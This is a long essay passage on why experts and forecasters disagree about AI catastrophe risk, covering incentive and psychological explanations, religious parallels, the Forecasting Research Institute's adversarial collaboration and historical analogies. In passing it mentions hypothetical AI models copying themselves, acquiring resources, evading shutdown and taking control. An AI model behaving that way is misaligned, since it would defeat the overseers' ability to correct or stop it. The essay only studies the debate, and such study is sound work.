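Psychologists have measured this pressure, though not in people arguing about AI. In a 1966 experiment, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly road-safety sign on their front lawns. Only 17% of those with no earlier request agreed, compared with 76% of those who had accepted a tiny sign on the same subject two weeks before. Public statements about AI could have a similar effect on the people who make them, whether they give warnings or, as LeCun has for years, reassurance. People can still resist the pressure, as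 Hinton, Yudkowsky and to some extent Pinker did when they publicly changed their positions.

Ng is more careful than many people who repeat his list. He says that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, so he prefers to argue about policies on their merits. He also discloses that he strongly sympathizes with the AI community and open-source software. His list shows that some people could profit from alarm, but not how many worried people do profit from it, or whether they would worry less if they didn't.

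The evidence that large AI companies want safety regulation in order to hurt smaller competitors is mixed. If they did, they should have welcomed SB-1047, a Californian AI safety bill, but OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it in 2024.

The marketing motive came up again in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people saw Hubinger's warning as either a terrible blunder or calculated "fear marketing", a few weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Newport has named the practice "doom trolling". In a passage quoted in Moneywise's *What's 'doom trolling'*, he complains that the companies "solemnly describe the harms that their models will cause, while acting helpless".

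The two readings of Hubinger's post rest on opposite guesses about what investors like, and his admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence would be odd advertising. As Axios points out, influential people in AI had been giving similar estimates for years before anyone was selling these shares. Coxon, by his own account, left Anthropic before he owned any of its shares, and Hinton became more outspoken after he left Google. The marketing explanation may be right about some company statements, but it doesn't explain what these people have said.

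Some people who worry about AI catastrophe have themselves questioned their community's incentives. Zack Davis, a longtime member of the rationalist community, published his correspondence with the New York Times reporter Cade Metz, in which he mentions a 2019 essay by Jessica Taylor, formerly of MIRI. Taylor argued that people have an incentive to invent reasons for expecting AGI soon, because this makes their own projects look important. That incentive would apply to safety charities as well as AI start-ups. Michael Vassar, who once ran the institute that became MIRI, speculated to Metz that demand for apocalyptic warnings had grown faster than Yudkowsky's record of correct predictions.

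The matching explanation for calm is that people who make their living by building AI would rather not believe it could kill everyone. A manager who came to believe it could lose a promotion, or even the job by saying so. O'Donovan and colleagues found that company researchers were more likely to say that the public worries too much, which slightly supports this explanation. Field's survey also supports it slightly, since people in industry agreed more than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated, but only by 0.3 points on a five-point scale. The gap should be wider if salaries strongly affected beliefs.

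Safety researchers scored 1.7 points lower than academics on the question about overstated risks. Their jobs depend on the risk being real, just as engineers' jobs depend on AI being worth building. Both groups may also have chosen work that suited their beliefs, so a study would have to follow the same people as they change jobs to isolate the effect of salary.

### Rationalists, engineers and academic critics

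Group loyalty can lead people to see the same event differently. In the early 1950s, Albert Hastorf and Hadley Cantril showed Princeton and Dartmouth students a film of a rough American football game between their teams. Princeton students counted more than twice as many fouls by the Dartmouth team as Dartmouth students did. An AI agent's behaviour in a test is at least as open to interpretation as a tackle, so group loyalty may also affect how people judge it.

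Many people who worry about AI catastrophe belong to the rationalist movement or to *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put much of its money into reducing existential risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports complaints that effective altruist organisations helped to fund AI Impacts, which ran the 2023 survey of AI researchers, and that the survey's wording favoured alarming answers. The wording did affect the results, since one version of the extinction question produced a median of 10% instead of 5%. But the respondents were AI researchers in general, and few of them were effective altruists.

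A group can have extreme opinions because it persuades its members or because it attracts people who already agree. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a rough idea of both effects. Among 89 people at a Harvard event, the mean estimate of existential risk from AI was 50.5% before anyone had spoken and 56.9% afterwards. AI researchers in the 2023 survey had a mean of 14.4% on a somewhat different question. Most of the gap between this audience and the researchers therefore existed before the event, presumably because worried people are more likely to attend. The mean rose by about six points during the event, but without a comparison group it is hard to say whether good arguments or a worried crowd caused the increase.

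We can't treat the audience's 89 answers as independent estimates, and the same goes for the views of people who agree within an AI safety organisation. We also can't infer from this whether the first people to become worried had good reasons.

Machine-learning researchers have professional norms that favor results others can measure and reproduce. Claims about a machine that nobody has built can't meet that standard, and a young researcher who raises the subject may look unserious. These norms help researchers judge whether a new method works, but they can also delay discussion of a possible danger until it can be measured. They may help explain why so many of Gates's interviewees had never heard of AI alignment, but professional loyalty can't have been a very strong barrier if one conversation had a lasting effect on so many of them.

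The academic critics of the AI industry form a third group. The *Executive Summary* from Princeton's AI and Society Lab says that people are having "the wrong nightmares" about AI, which could cause social havoc long before a superintelligence saves or kills anyone. It suggests that technologists close to a new technology tend to misjudge its effects at first, partly because they concentrate on changes to individuals. This explanation at least applies equally to utopians and doomers, and the summary grants that many of the risks in the debate deserve attention. But scholars who study how technology changes society also have a professional interest in questions that their methods can answer, and dismissing their priorities on that ground would be just as unfair.

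People also show group loyalty in the comparisons they choose. Field likens skepticism about AI risk to skepticism about climate science, which has delayed policy. The comparison discredits doubters by association before anyone has examined their doubts. It also assumes that the case for AI catastrophe is about as well established as climate science, which most skeptics deny.

### Salvation and apocalypse

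The historian David Noble argued in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that Western engineers have pursued religious goals since the Middle Ages. On his account, Christians came to see the useful arts as a way to recover the perfection that Adam lost, and AI researchers inherited this hope in the form of an immortal mind freed from the body. In "Apocalyptic AI" (2008), Robert Geraci wrote that Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers felt alienated from a corrupt world and expected a new one, where the saved would live in purified bodies. He found the same pattern in Moravec and Kurzweil, who expect people to leave their bodies for machines.

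This comparison began as an explanation of hope, because Moravec and Kurzweil are enthusiasts. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, draws on Geraci and extends it to fear. Thelot sees a parallel between the ultimate trial that some people expect superintelligence to bring and the coming of the hostile powers Gog and Magog, which in Jewish thought is a final crisis before redemption.

In *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, Watkins (2025) argues that apocalyptic stories give history the shape of a human life, with an ending that makes sense of the middle, and that Yudkowsky is really writing about his fear of death. He quotes Yudkowsky on his grief at the death of his nineteen-year-old brother in 2004. The fear may be real, but it can't explain Yudkowsky's conclusion, because it is compatible with both racing to build superintelligence and banning it. As a teenager, Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence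 as soon as possible because he thought it would end death. Watkins also concedes that he "can't tell you if AI will one day kill us all".

Davis answered the comparison with religion in an August 2025 letter to Metz. He had made it himself at seventeen, when he wrote in his diary that dreams of a technological paradise were like religious stories of salvation, only more plausible. His argument against it runs roughly as follows:

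1. Kurzweil's promises of immortality resemble religion more closely than Yudkowsky's arguments do.
2. If the religious resemblance were what attracted people, Kurzweil should have founded the more influential movement.
3. Yudkowsky did, because people used to the language of science and technology found his reasoning credible.
4. So the resemblance doesn't explain why they believed him.

The third step is open to doubt, since a religious hope in technical language might appeal to engineers more than one in plain religious language. Davis's objection to sorting beliefs by the kind of story they resemble is stronger. The concerned put AI in the same category as asteroid strikes and global warming. A forecast of an asteroid impact would also resemble the Book of Revelation, but astronomers would still have to calculate the orbit to find out whether the forecast was right.

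Matthew Billet and colleagues surveyed more than 3,400 people in the United States and Canada. UBC's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* reports that nearly a third of the 1,409 respondents in the American national sample expected the world to end in their lifetime. Billet told DW that people who expect this tend to see AI, climate change and pandemics as more severe risks, and want costly action to stop them. But not all of them respond this way. Petrova (2026) explains in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* that some expect a religious prophecy to come true and others an environmental collapse, and that the kind of story they believe affects whether they want to prevent a crisis or ignore it.

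An old religious expectation that the world will end might make people afraid of AI, or fear of AI and climate change might persuade them that the end is near. Religious people also don't all hold the same views on AI. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) found that among AI researchers, the more religious were more in favour of governments encouraging AI that could have feelings, while among the general public, the more religious were more in favour of banning it. Religion may influence how people imagine the future of AI, but nobody has shown that it determines what informed people expect.

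### Diagnosing the concerned

*Paranoia, Cognitive Biases, and Catastrophic Thought Patterns*, a post on LessWrong, attributes extreme fear of AI to mental disorder. It compares people who expect AI to betray humanity to patients with paranoid personality disorder, and people who can't stop thinking about the danger to patients with obsessive-compulsive or generalised anxiety disorder. It also claims that people who credit AI with godlike powers resemble those with schizotypal disorder or schizophrenia, and that people who see themselves as prophets show a grandiosity common in bipolar mania.

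The post fails the first test because it contains no measurements. It doesn't compare rates of these disorders between concerned and skeptical people, or cite anyone who has.

It fails the second because anxiety can be a response to danger. The post accepts that fear of nuclear war was rational during the Cold War, since the weapons were real and observable. People who dug shelters and read every bulletin were not ill for doing so. Whether an obsession with AI is a symptom depends partly on how dangerous AI is, and the post assumes that the extreme fears are speculation. It also says that many of the concerned imagine AI as malevolent, which Yudkowsky and Soares explicitly do not.

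On the third test, the post doesn't diagnose anyone who is calm about AI. A hostile writer could easily invent such a diagnosis by calling confidence in one's own machines grandiosity and indifference to a warning a lack of empathy. It would be as worthless as the post's diagnosis, and as insulting to people who have these disorders.

### The evidence for each explanation

The verdicts in this table are about explanations of what informed people believe, so evidence from the general public counts for little unless someone finds the same pattern among experts.

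| Explanation | Side it targets | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dread and vivid fiction | Concerned | Slovic measured dread in the public, and his experts mostly ignored it | Plausible for the public, untested for AI experts |
| Nervous or gloomy temperament | Concerned | Hedrih reports a link with neuroticism in 402 Americans | Some support in the public; placid people may err the other way |
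| Avoidance, normalcy bias or no image of the danger | Skeptical | Coleman and colleagues found that priorities don't follow probabilities | May explain inaction, but not low estimates |
| Attention, investment and regulation | Concerned | Ng's observations, with cases such as Coxon's against | Reason to discount some company statements |
| Salaries and careers | Skeptical | Company researchers are slightly less worried in two surveys | Weak support; safety researchers have careers at stake too |
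| Commitment and consistency | Concerned, in Ng's account | Strong evidence in other settings, none on AI | Applies equally to both |
| Rationalists and effective altruists | Concerned | Schubert and colleagues found distinctive values; the Harvard audience was worried before it arrived | Reason not to count members as independent witnesses |
| Professional norms and academic critics | Skeptical | Many of Gates's interviewees had never heard of alignment | Partial explanation of neglect, weaker for those who know the arguments |
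| Inherited religious stories | Both | Close parallels; mixed results on religiosity | Resemblance without a demonstrated cause |
| Mental disorder | Concerned | None | Fails all three tests |

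## Worldviews, and what a structured debate between the sides found

On present evidence, none of those causes explains much of the disagreement between informed people. The two sides may instead start from such different assumptions that the same argument looks strong to one and weak to the other. Sigal Samuel, a journalist trained in philosophy, came to suspect this when she read Yudkowsky and Soares's book alongside the case for AI as a normal technology, as she describes in her Vox essay *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview* (2025). Each case persuaded her while she was reading it, but she found it hard to take both seriously at once. The experience reminded her of the drawing that can look like a duck or a rabbit, but never both together.

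Samuel concluded that she was comparing two worldviews, which she describes as combinations of basic assumptions, evidence and methods for interpreting it, ways of making predictions, and values. These parts fit together so well that a reader may not notice if one is wrong. For example, people who see AI as normal technology expect society to adapt to it as it adapted to electricity. The history of electricity is good evidence for this only if AI resembles electricity in the ways that matter, which the other side denies. Soares, who told Samuel that his estimate was above 95%, objected even to the word "risk", because people in a car heading for a cliff don't discuss "gravity risk". That comparison is convincing only to people who already expect catastrophe.

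Calling a position a worldview can also be a way to avoid answering it, which is another case of Bulverism. The essay's title encourages this because its accusation is aimed only at the doomers, but Samuel applies her account to both sides and recommends breaking each story into parts and testing them. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions, had tried something similar two years earlier.

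### Eight weeks of argument

In 2022 FRI ran a tournament in which, according to Hadshar, 169 people made forecasts about threats to humanity. Eighty were *superforecasters*, generalists with a measured record of accurate forecasts about near-term world events, and 89 were experts. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Participants had four months to discuss their forecasts and incentives to share their best arguments, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side moved the other much. Scott Alexander and other readers suspected that many participants were new to the arguments about AI and had too little time to absorb them.

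FRI therefore ran a smaller and more intensive project in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out what would change their minds. The 11 skeptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. FRI expected the 11 concerned participants to put the risk above 10%. It found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and then through a wider search for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject.

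The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, either fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy was smaller than $1 trillion a year. A world in which AI took control but kept billions of people alive would not count.

Participants argued on an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for evidence that might narrow their disagreement. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

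The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. In terms of odds, the concerned median went from about 330 times the skeptical one to about 210 times. News events contributed to this convergence, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited how governments and the public had responded to AI after the release of GPT-4. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. Their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, even though their median rose.

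Small shifts in belief may be normal when opponents work together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their opponents whether anyone's beliefs had changed. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify.

Twenty-two people can't represent everyone who has thought about AI, and FRI chose these 22 because their views were far apart. Nearly all the skeptics were generalists, so the project did not test what happens when a skeptic like LeCun, who builds AI and has his own theory of it, spends weeks with a safety researcher. The preparation was also one-sided. FRI asked the skeptics to read essays by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, on why this may be the most important century in history, and most of them attended question sessions with experts on AI risk. The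 skeptics moved much less than would be expected if one-sided reading were enough to change people's minds.

### Whether they understood each other

FRI considered four explanations for the persistent gap. The simplest was that the participants had not engaged properly or had misunderstood each other. To check this, it asked everyone at the end for the three best arguments on each side.

Each side summarised the other's case well. Skeptics said that many things would have to go wrong in a short time for humanity to die out by 2100, that killing everybody is hard, and that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples. Concerned participants listed the same points when they summarised the skeptics' case. Skeptics could explain why alignment might be hard and why competition might make AI companies careless. One skeptic, whom the report calls Blake, even imitated the concerned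 side's tone, complaining of the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness". The main mismatch was that skeptics thought caution about unlikely disasters was one of the best arguments for concern, while concerned participants seldom mentioned it. They thought the disaster was fairly likely, so they had less need of that argument.

Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against the idea that misunderstanding explains the disagreement. However, a few participants still thought the other side had missed their point, and people can summarise an argument without feeling its force.

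Skeptics spent longer on each question, met more deadlines and answered email more readily than the concerned group, so FRI suggests that they may be more *conscientious* (organised and dutiful). Some early reviewers of its report guessed that the concerned group was higher in *openness to experience*, which includes curiosity and a taste for new ideas.

Both are guesses, since FRI gave nobody a personality test. Recruitment could also explain the difference in conduct. FRI recruited the concerned largely by recommendation, but it picked skeptics who had already finished a long tournament and written careful explanations, and it gave them extra work. Even if the conjecture is right, it doesn't favour either side. A conscientious person might check an argument more carefully or stick too closely to familiar methods, and an open person might recognise a new danger early or accept an exciting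 but mistaken idea.

### What could change their minds by 2030

If the two sides disagreed mainly about the next few years, events would soon settle the argument. FRI looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change people's views on the larger dispute. It collected about 250 ideas with the participants and turned the best into 33 short questions, nearly all about events before 2030. Participants estimated how likely each event was, and how likely an AI catastrophe by 2100 would be if the event happened.

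Suppose a concerned participant now puts the risk of catastrophe at 25%. This person gives some reassuring event a 20% chance of happening, and would lower the estimate to 6.2% if it happened and raise it to 29.7% if it did not. The two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, have to average out to the present one:

0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%

If they averaged out to something else, the participant would already expect to change their mind in a particular direction, and should do so now.

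FRI compared cruxes with a perfect oracle that would reveal whether the catastrophe will happen. A standard measure of the uncertainty in a probability *p* is

H(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)

which is zero when *p* is 0 or 1 and highest when *p* is 50%. With logarithms to base 10, the participant's uncertainty at 25% is 0.244. It would be 0.101 at 6.2% and 0.264 at 29.7%, so the average uncertainty after the event is decided would be 0.20 × 0.101 + 0.80 × 0.264, or about 0.231. The crux is therefore expected to remove only about 5% of the uncertainty, though it might cut this person's estimate by three-quarters. It will probably turn out the other way and leave the person slightly more worried than before.

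For the median concerned participant, even the most informative crux provided only 5.3% of the information an oracle could, and for the median skeptic 9.5%. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% is especially hard to move by any event they consider likely, because they can't, without contradicting themselves, expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising their estimate to 1%.

The table gives the median answers on five questions. Before considering any of these events, the median concerned participant put the risk at 25%, and the median skeptic put it at 0.1%.

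| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Skeptical: chance of event | Skeptical: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts chosen by the concerned side agree that a theoretical solution to alignment should work | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
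| Two major powers declare war on each other and fight for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| US economic growth averages 4% a year or more | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.1% |

Each side's most informative question, apart from one about economic growth by 2070, was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If alignment researchers changed their minds, that would reassure the concerned more than almost anything else, but seven of the nine skeptics who answered that question would ignore it. One of them, Gus, explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me". This is close to Elga's case of Ann and Beth, who disagree about so much that neither counts the other as a peer. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly treat such a change as a sign that new evidence has appeared, though participants could also simply be deferring to their friends.

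Several subjects that come up constantly in public arguments about AI made little difference. Neither faster American growth nor a law requiring companies to test AI before releasing it would affect the median estimate on either side. The two sides disagreed more about the chance of explosive growth, defined as the world economy growing by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. The concerned group's median was 43% and the skeptics' was 2%. Of the 22 participants, ten thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some took it as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others as a sign that people had controlled powerful AI well enough to profit from it.

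The answers were also somewhat unstable. FRI asked twice about a series of increasingly deadly AI incidents, first in a version meant to take ten minutes and then in a more careful one of about an hour. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk if the incidents happened fell from 37% in the short version to 17% in the long one. With so few participants, the exact ranking of most cruxes means little.

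### Why the best shared crux closes so little of the gap

FRI also looked for questions whose answers would bring the two sides closer together, and calculated each question's expected effect on all 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. The best question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being switched off outside the laboratory. Two versions of this question ranked first for 49 of the pairs, while no other question ranked first for more than seven.

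For the median pair, Blake and a concerned participant called Yael, the figures were as follows.

| | Blake (skeptical) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance of such a finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

FRI combined the two probabilities of the finding using the geometric mean of their odds, giving about 22.2%. The gap in 2030 would be 30.3 points with the finding and 19.2 without it, so the expected gap is 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than now. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale and put the reduction slightly higher, at 1.2 points, or 5.35% of the original gap.

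The gap closes so little because a worrying finding would drive the pair further apart. Yael's estimate would rise by almost eight points and Blake's would hardly move. They would come closer only if evaluators found nothing, and then only because Yael would be less worried. Even the small narrowing expected on average depends on their disagreement about how likely the finding is. Each expects their own estimate to stay the same on average, Yael's at 22.9% and Blake's at 0.20%. If they agreed on the probability of the finding, the expected gap would stay at 22.7 points.

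Some skeptics were more willing to change their minds than Blake. The median skeptic would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1% after such a finding, but gave the finding only a 1% chance. Skeptics and concerned participants may also picture different events when they read the same question. If they were asked what they would think if an AI resisted being shut down, concerned participants might imagine a machine defying a government, while skeptics might imagine a technicality in a laboratory test. Their answers would then reflect how dangerous they already thought AI was.

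FRI may have missed better questions, or people may not be able to learn much about the seventy years after 2030 from any event before then. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that if a single question could resolve most of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

### The next thousand years

The groups were much closer in their long-run expectations for AI. The skeptics gave a median 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. These skeptics' low estimates of catastrophe were therefore not based on doubts that such AI was possible.

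A participant suggested asking about a wider range of harms over a longer period. FRI asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, a halving of the population, or a fall in average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale. These are the medians for each period.

| Period | Concerned | Skeptical |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
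| Whole period | 40% | 30% |

(The figures are medians of separate answers, so the periods do not add up exactly to the total.)

On this question, the two sides disagree mostly about timing. Concerned participants expect most of the danger to come this century, presumably because people will by then have either learned to control AI or lost to it. Skeptics expect the danger to be spread over a thousand years. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045. The skeptics' median was 2450, though three of the 11 skeptics answered "never".

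The skeptics gave several reasons for expecting a long delay between powerful AI and AI in charge. Machines that think well may still be clumsy in the physical world, and a few important tasks may keep needing people for a long time, as happened with self-driving cars. People may also decide not to use what they have built. The median skeptic gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely used, because of its cost or a deliberate decision, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant.

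80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) named the skeptics' long-run pessimism as one of the project's most thought-provoking results. Several skeptics said they were worried about AI too, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for policy to differ whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%.

But 30% and 40% look so similar partly because the question covers so many outcomes, counting a miserable but living population the same as an extinct one. The two groups still differed widely on extinction itself. The concerned group's median for AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100 was 12%, 600 times the skeptics' 0.02%. The gap stayed wide even when disasters with many survivors were counted too. The medians for AI killing more than 60% of people within five years were 32% for the concerned group and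 1% for the skeptics. Many participants also pointed out that nobody has a track record of forecasting a thousand years ahead.

The timing also matters for what people should do. There may be centuries to study AI and correct mistakes if it won't take charge until 2450, but about two decades if it will do so in 2045.

### Slow change, extinct mammals and long arguments

Rosenberg and colleagues traced much of the remaining disagreement to differences that go beyond AI. The skeptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, so the claim that humanity will suddenly go extinct would need extraordinary evidence. The concerned started from the fact that large mammals died out on most continents when humans arrived. They thought people can expect something similar once AI is much more capable than humans.

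Each starting point has an obvious weakness. The large mammals had survived for a very long time before humans reached them, but that record did not protect them. However, they did not design humans and could not test them first, whereas people design AI systems and can test them. Facts can still influence these assumptions. One concerned participant lowered their estimate after learning more about how often other species had died out once humans appeared.

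The sides also differed in how much they trusted a long chain of reasoning. A skeptic called Claire thought extinction required many steps, "each with varying probabilities (many of which are quite low)". If an argument has five steps and each has a 50% chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion has a probability of about 3%. At 80% a step, it is about 33%. People who disagree moderately about every step can therefore disagree widely about the conclusion, even though no single step explains the gap.

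Multiplying probabilities can also make survival look unlikely. Yael observed that survival, too, depends on many things. Somebody may have to solve alignment, every leading company may have to use the solution, and governments may have to stop the ones that don't. If each of five such conditions has a 50% chance, the chance of getting all five is again about 3%. The answer depends on whether one treats survival or catastrophe as the outcome that needs a list of conditions.

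The theoretical solution to alignment in the table of events shows this difference in trust most clearly. Both groups gave it a 5% chance. If it appeared, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate of the risk from 25% to 2%, while the median skeptic would stay at 0.1%. The skeptics were more interested in demonstrations, such as an AI interfering in an election on its own initiative. A theoretical solution may also have mattered less to them because they already expected people to control AI, and they may not have trusted the experts the concerned side had chosen to judge it.

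Critics of Yudkowsky and Soares's book share the skeptics' distrust. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* calls the book's case "a daisy chain of thought experiments". Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that the book relies on parables and offers no theory that data could refute. Mechanize is a company that wants to automate as much human work as possible, but its objection has merit, because a theory that predicts disaster only from machines nobody has built is hard to test before the disaster would happen.

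Skeptics face this difficulty too, because they predict that people will keep control of far more capable machines that nobody has built. They can point to many technologies that people have controlled, but they need a theoretical argument to show that such machines will be like those technologies. FRI would like to know whether people who trust long arguments make better or worse forecasts in general. An answer would help readers decide whether to trust such arguments, whichever side they favour on AI.

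### Where the burden of proof lies

People who agree on the probability of catastrophe may still disagree about which side has the burden of proof. Rob Bensinger, who handles research communication at MIRI, made this argument about machine-learning researchers in 2023. In a 2022 survey, 48% of the researchers who replied gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome from AI, such as human extinction. Bensinger found it strange that the field carried on much as usual. He thought most researchers had no confident argument for safety, but assumed that things would go well and that nothing needed to change until overwhelming evidence showed otherwise.

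Bensinger traces part of this to two meanings of "conservative", using Yudkowsky's example of a toll bridge. A conservative accountant forecasting the bridge's income assumes that half as many cars as expected will use it, while a conservative engineer assumes ten times as many vehicles, most of them heavy trucks. A researcher who predicts that AI will have modest effects is being conservative like the accountant. Bensinger wants people who build AI to be conservative like the engineer and assume that it may turn out very powerful.

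He gives three further reasons for the inaction. Researchers are waiting for an unmistakable alarm, though the early signs may always be open to argument. They treat future AI as if it will be like the AI they already know. And they think about extinction in the detached way people think about myths, so it doesn't seem to call for action the way a sick child would.

One reader of Bensinger's argument objected that he takes the survey answers too literally. Researchers can write down 10% because a form asks for a number, without actually believing that the chance of extinction is 10%. Many may think that abstract arguments provide no evidence either way until somebody has run a relevant experiment. If so, they are not neglecting a danger they believe in, and it makes little sense to tell them to act on their own probabilities. About 17% of the researchers invited had answered, and those who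 did may have been more worried than the rest.

A more general objection is that a demand for proof of safety could stop almost any new technology, because people can nearly always describe a possible disaster, and stopping also does harm. Bensinger guards against this by saying that AI catastrophe should not be a top priority if it is very unlikely. But applying that condition requires at least a rough estimate of the probability, which the burden of proof can't provide. The engineer can use her assumption about trucks to decide how strong to make the bridge, but not to predict how many trucks will come.

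People on opposite sides can also agree about the burden of proof. The skeptic in FRI's debate who wanted the same policy whether the chance of mass death was 1% or 25% accepted Bensinger's standard for action but still gave a low estimate of the risk.

### Deep atheism

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds something more basic than a rule about evidence in the concerned position. In a series of essays published in 2024 he called it *deep atheism*. An ordinary atheist thinks there is no God. A deep atheist also distrusts whatever might take God's place as a guarantee that things will turn out well, including nature and intelligence. Carlsmith takes Yudkowsky as his main example. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

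1. Nature is indifferent. It produced cancer and parasites as readily as kindness.
2. Intelligence helps a mind get what it wants, but doesn't make it want good things.
3. So a powerful mind left to develop by itself will probably not care about what humans value.
4. The future will therefore go well only if someone with good values steers it.

Carlsmith's series also discusses Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska and believed he had a bond with them. In 2003 a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend. A deep atheist would say that Treadwell saw friendship in the bears because he wanted to, and that people may do the same with a machine that seems friendly.

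This outlook helps explain some positions that otherwise look odd. Yudkowsky stopped wanting to speed up the development of superintelligence when he lost his trust that intelligence leads to goodness. Sutton, who accepts machines as humanity's successors, seems to have kept much of that trust.

Carlsmith himself raises an objection in a later essay in the series. He asks why the distrust should apply only to machines, when people's values differ too. If a small error in the values of a powerful enough AI would ruin the future, a small difference between two people's values might do the same if either of them became powerful enough. A consistent deep atheist would then trust hardly anyone else with that much power, and might want to seize it first. Anyone who thinks people could share power safely despite their ordinary differences has already accepted that values needn't match exactly. They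 can still distrust AI, but they need a reason to think its values would be much further from ours than our neighbours' are.

Deep atheism also describes the concerned better than it distinguishes them from the skeptics. LeCun's guardrails and Pinker's account of despots show that neither man trusts minds to become good on their own. They trust people to notice faults and fix them, and FRI's skeptics said much the same. A deep atheist could share that trust if AI developed slowly enough for the fixes to work.

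## What the history of technology is taken to show

The time people would have to notice and fix faults in AI depends partly on how quickly the technology changes the world. Skeptics and the concerned both look to history for an answer, but to different episodes. Skeptics point to electricity, which took decades to transform industry, and to a long list of predicted disasters that never came. The concerned point to the atomic bomb, and to the fate of other species once humans had spread across the world.

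### Electricity and the factory

The skeptics' favourite case comes from *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David. Economists at the time were puzzled that measured productivity was growing slowly despite rapid invention in computing and communications. David argued that electricity had followed the same course a century earlier.

Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet according to the History News Network's summary of David's argument, a thoughtful observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient. Buteau's *New Technologies Take Time to Reach the Productivity Stats* gives David's figures for 1899, when only 3% of American homes had electric light and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power used by factory machinery. Both shares reached half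 only in the 1920s, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* from Faster, Please!

Factories were slow to benefit from electricity because their buildings were designed for steam. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine that drove every machine through belts, so owners stacked several floors around it and put each machine where a belt could reach. Swapping the engine for one big electric motor saved little. The large gains came when owners gave machines their own motors and could arrange them in the order of the work. That usually meant building a new factory, and it didn't pay to scrap an old one that still ran. Managers also had to find new ways to hire, train and supervise. Once enough factories had made these changes, productivity growth rose by about five percentage points in the decade after 1919.

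AI might spread faster, because a lawyer can start using a chatbot by opening a web page. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution*, a later paper that extends David's argument, defends the comparison against critics who think electrification and computing have little in common. But if old buildings caused much of the delay, the comparison holds for AI only so far as something else causes a similar delay, as skeptics think habits, rules and organisations do.

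### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, developed this into the fullest skeptical reading of history in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they don't mean unimportant, since they also call electricity and the internet normal. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A better AI method changes little until somebody turns it into a product and people reorganise their work around the product.
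2. Each of these stages has a speed limit. A program can teach itself chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took over two decades, because mistakes on real roads kill people. Organisations also change slowly, and nobody has written down much of what they know.
3. Electricity, computers and the internet each took decades to pass through these stages, and AI is similar enough that we should expect the same unless specific evidence shows otherwise.
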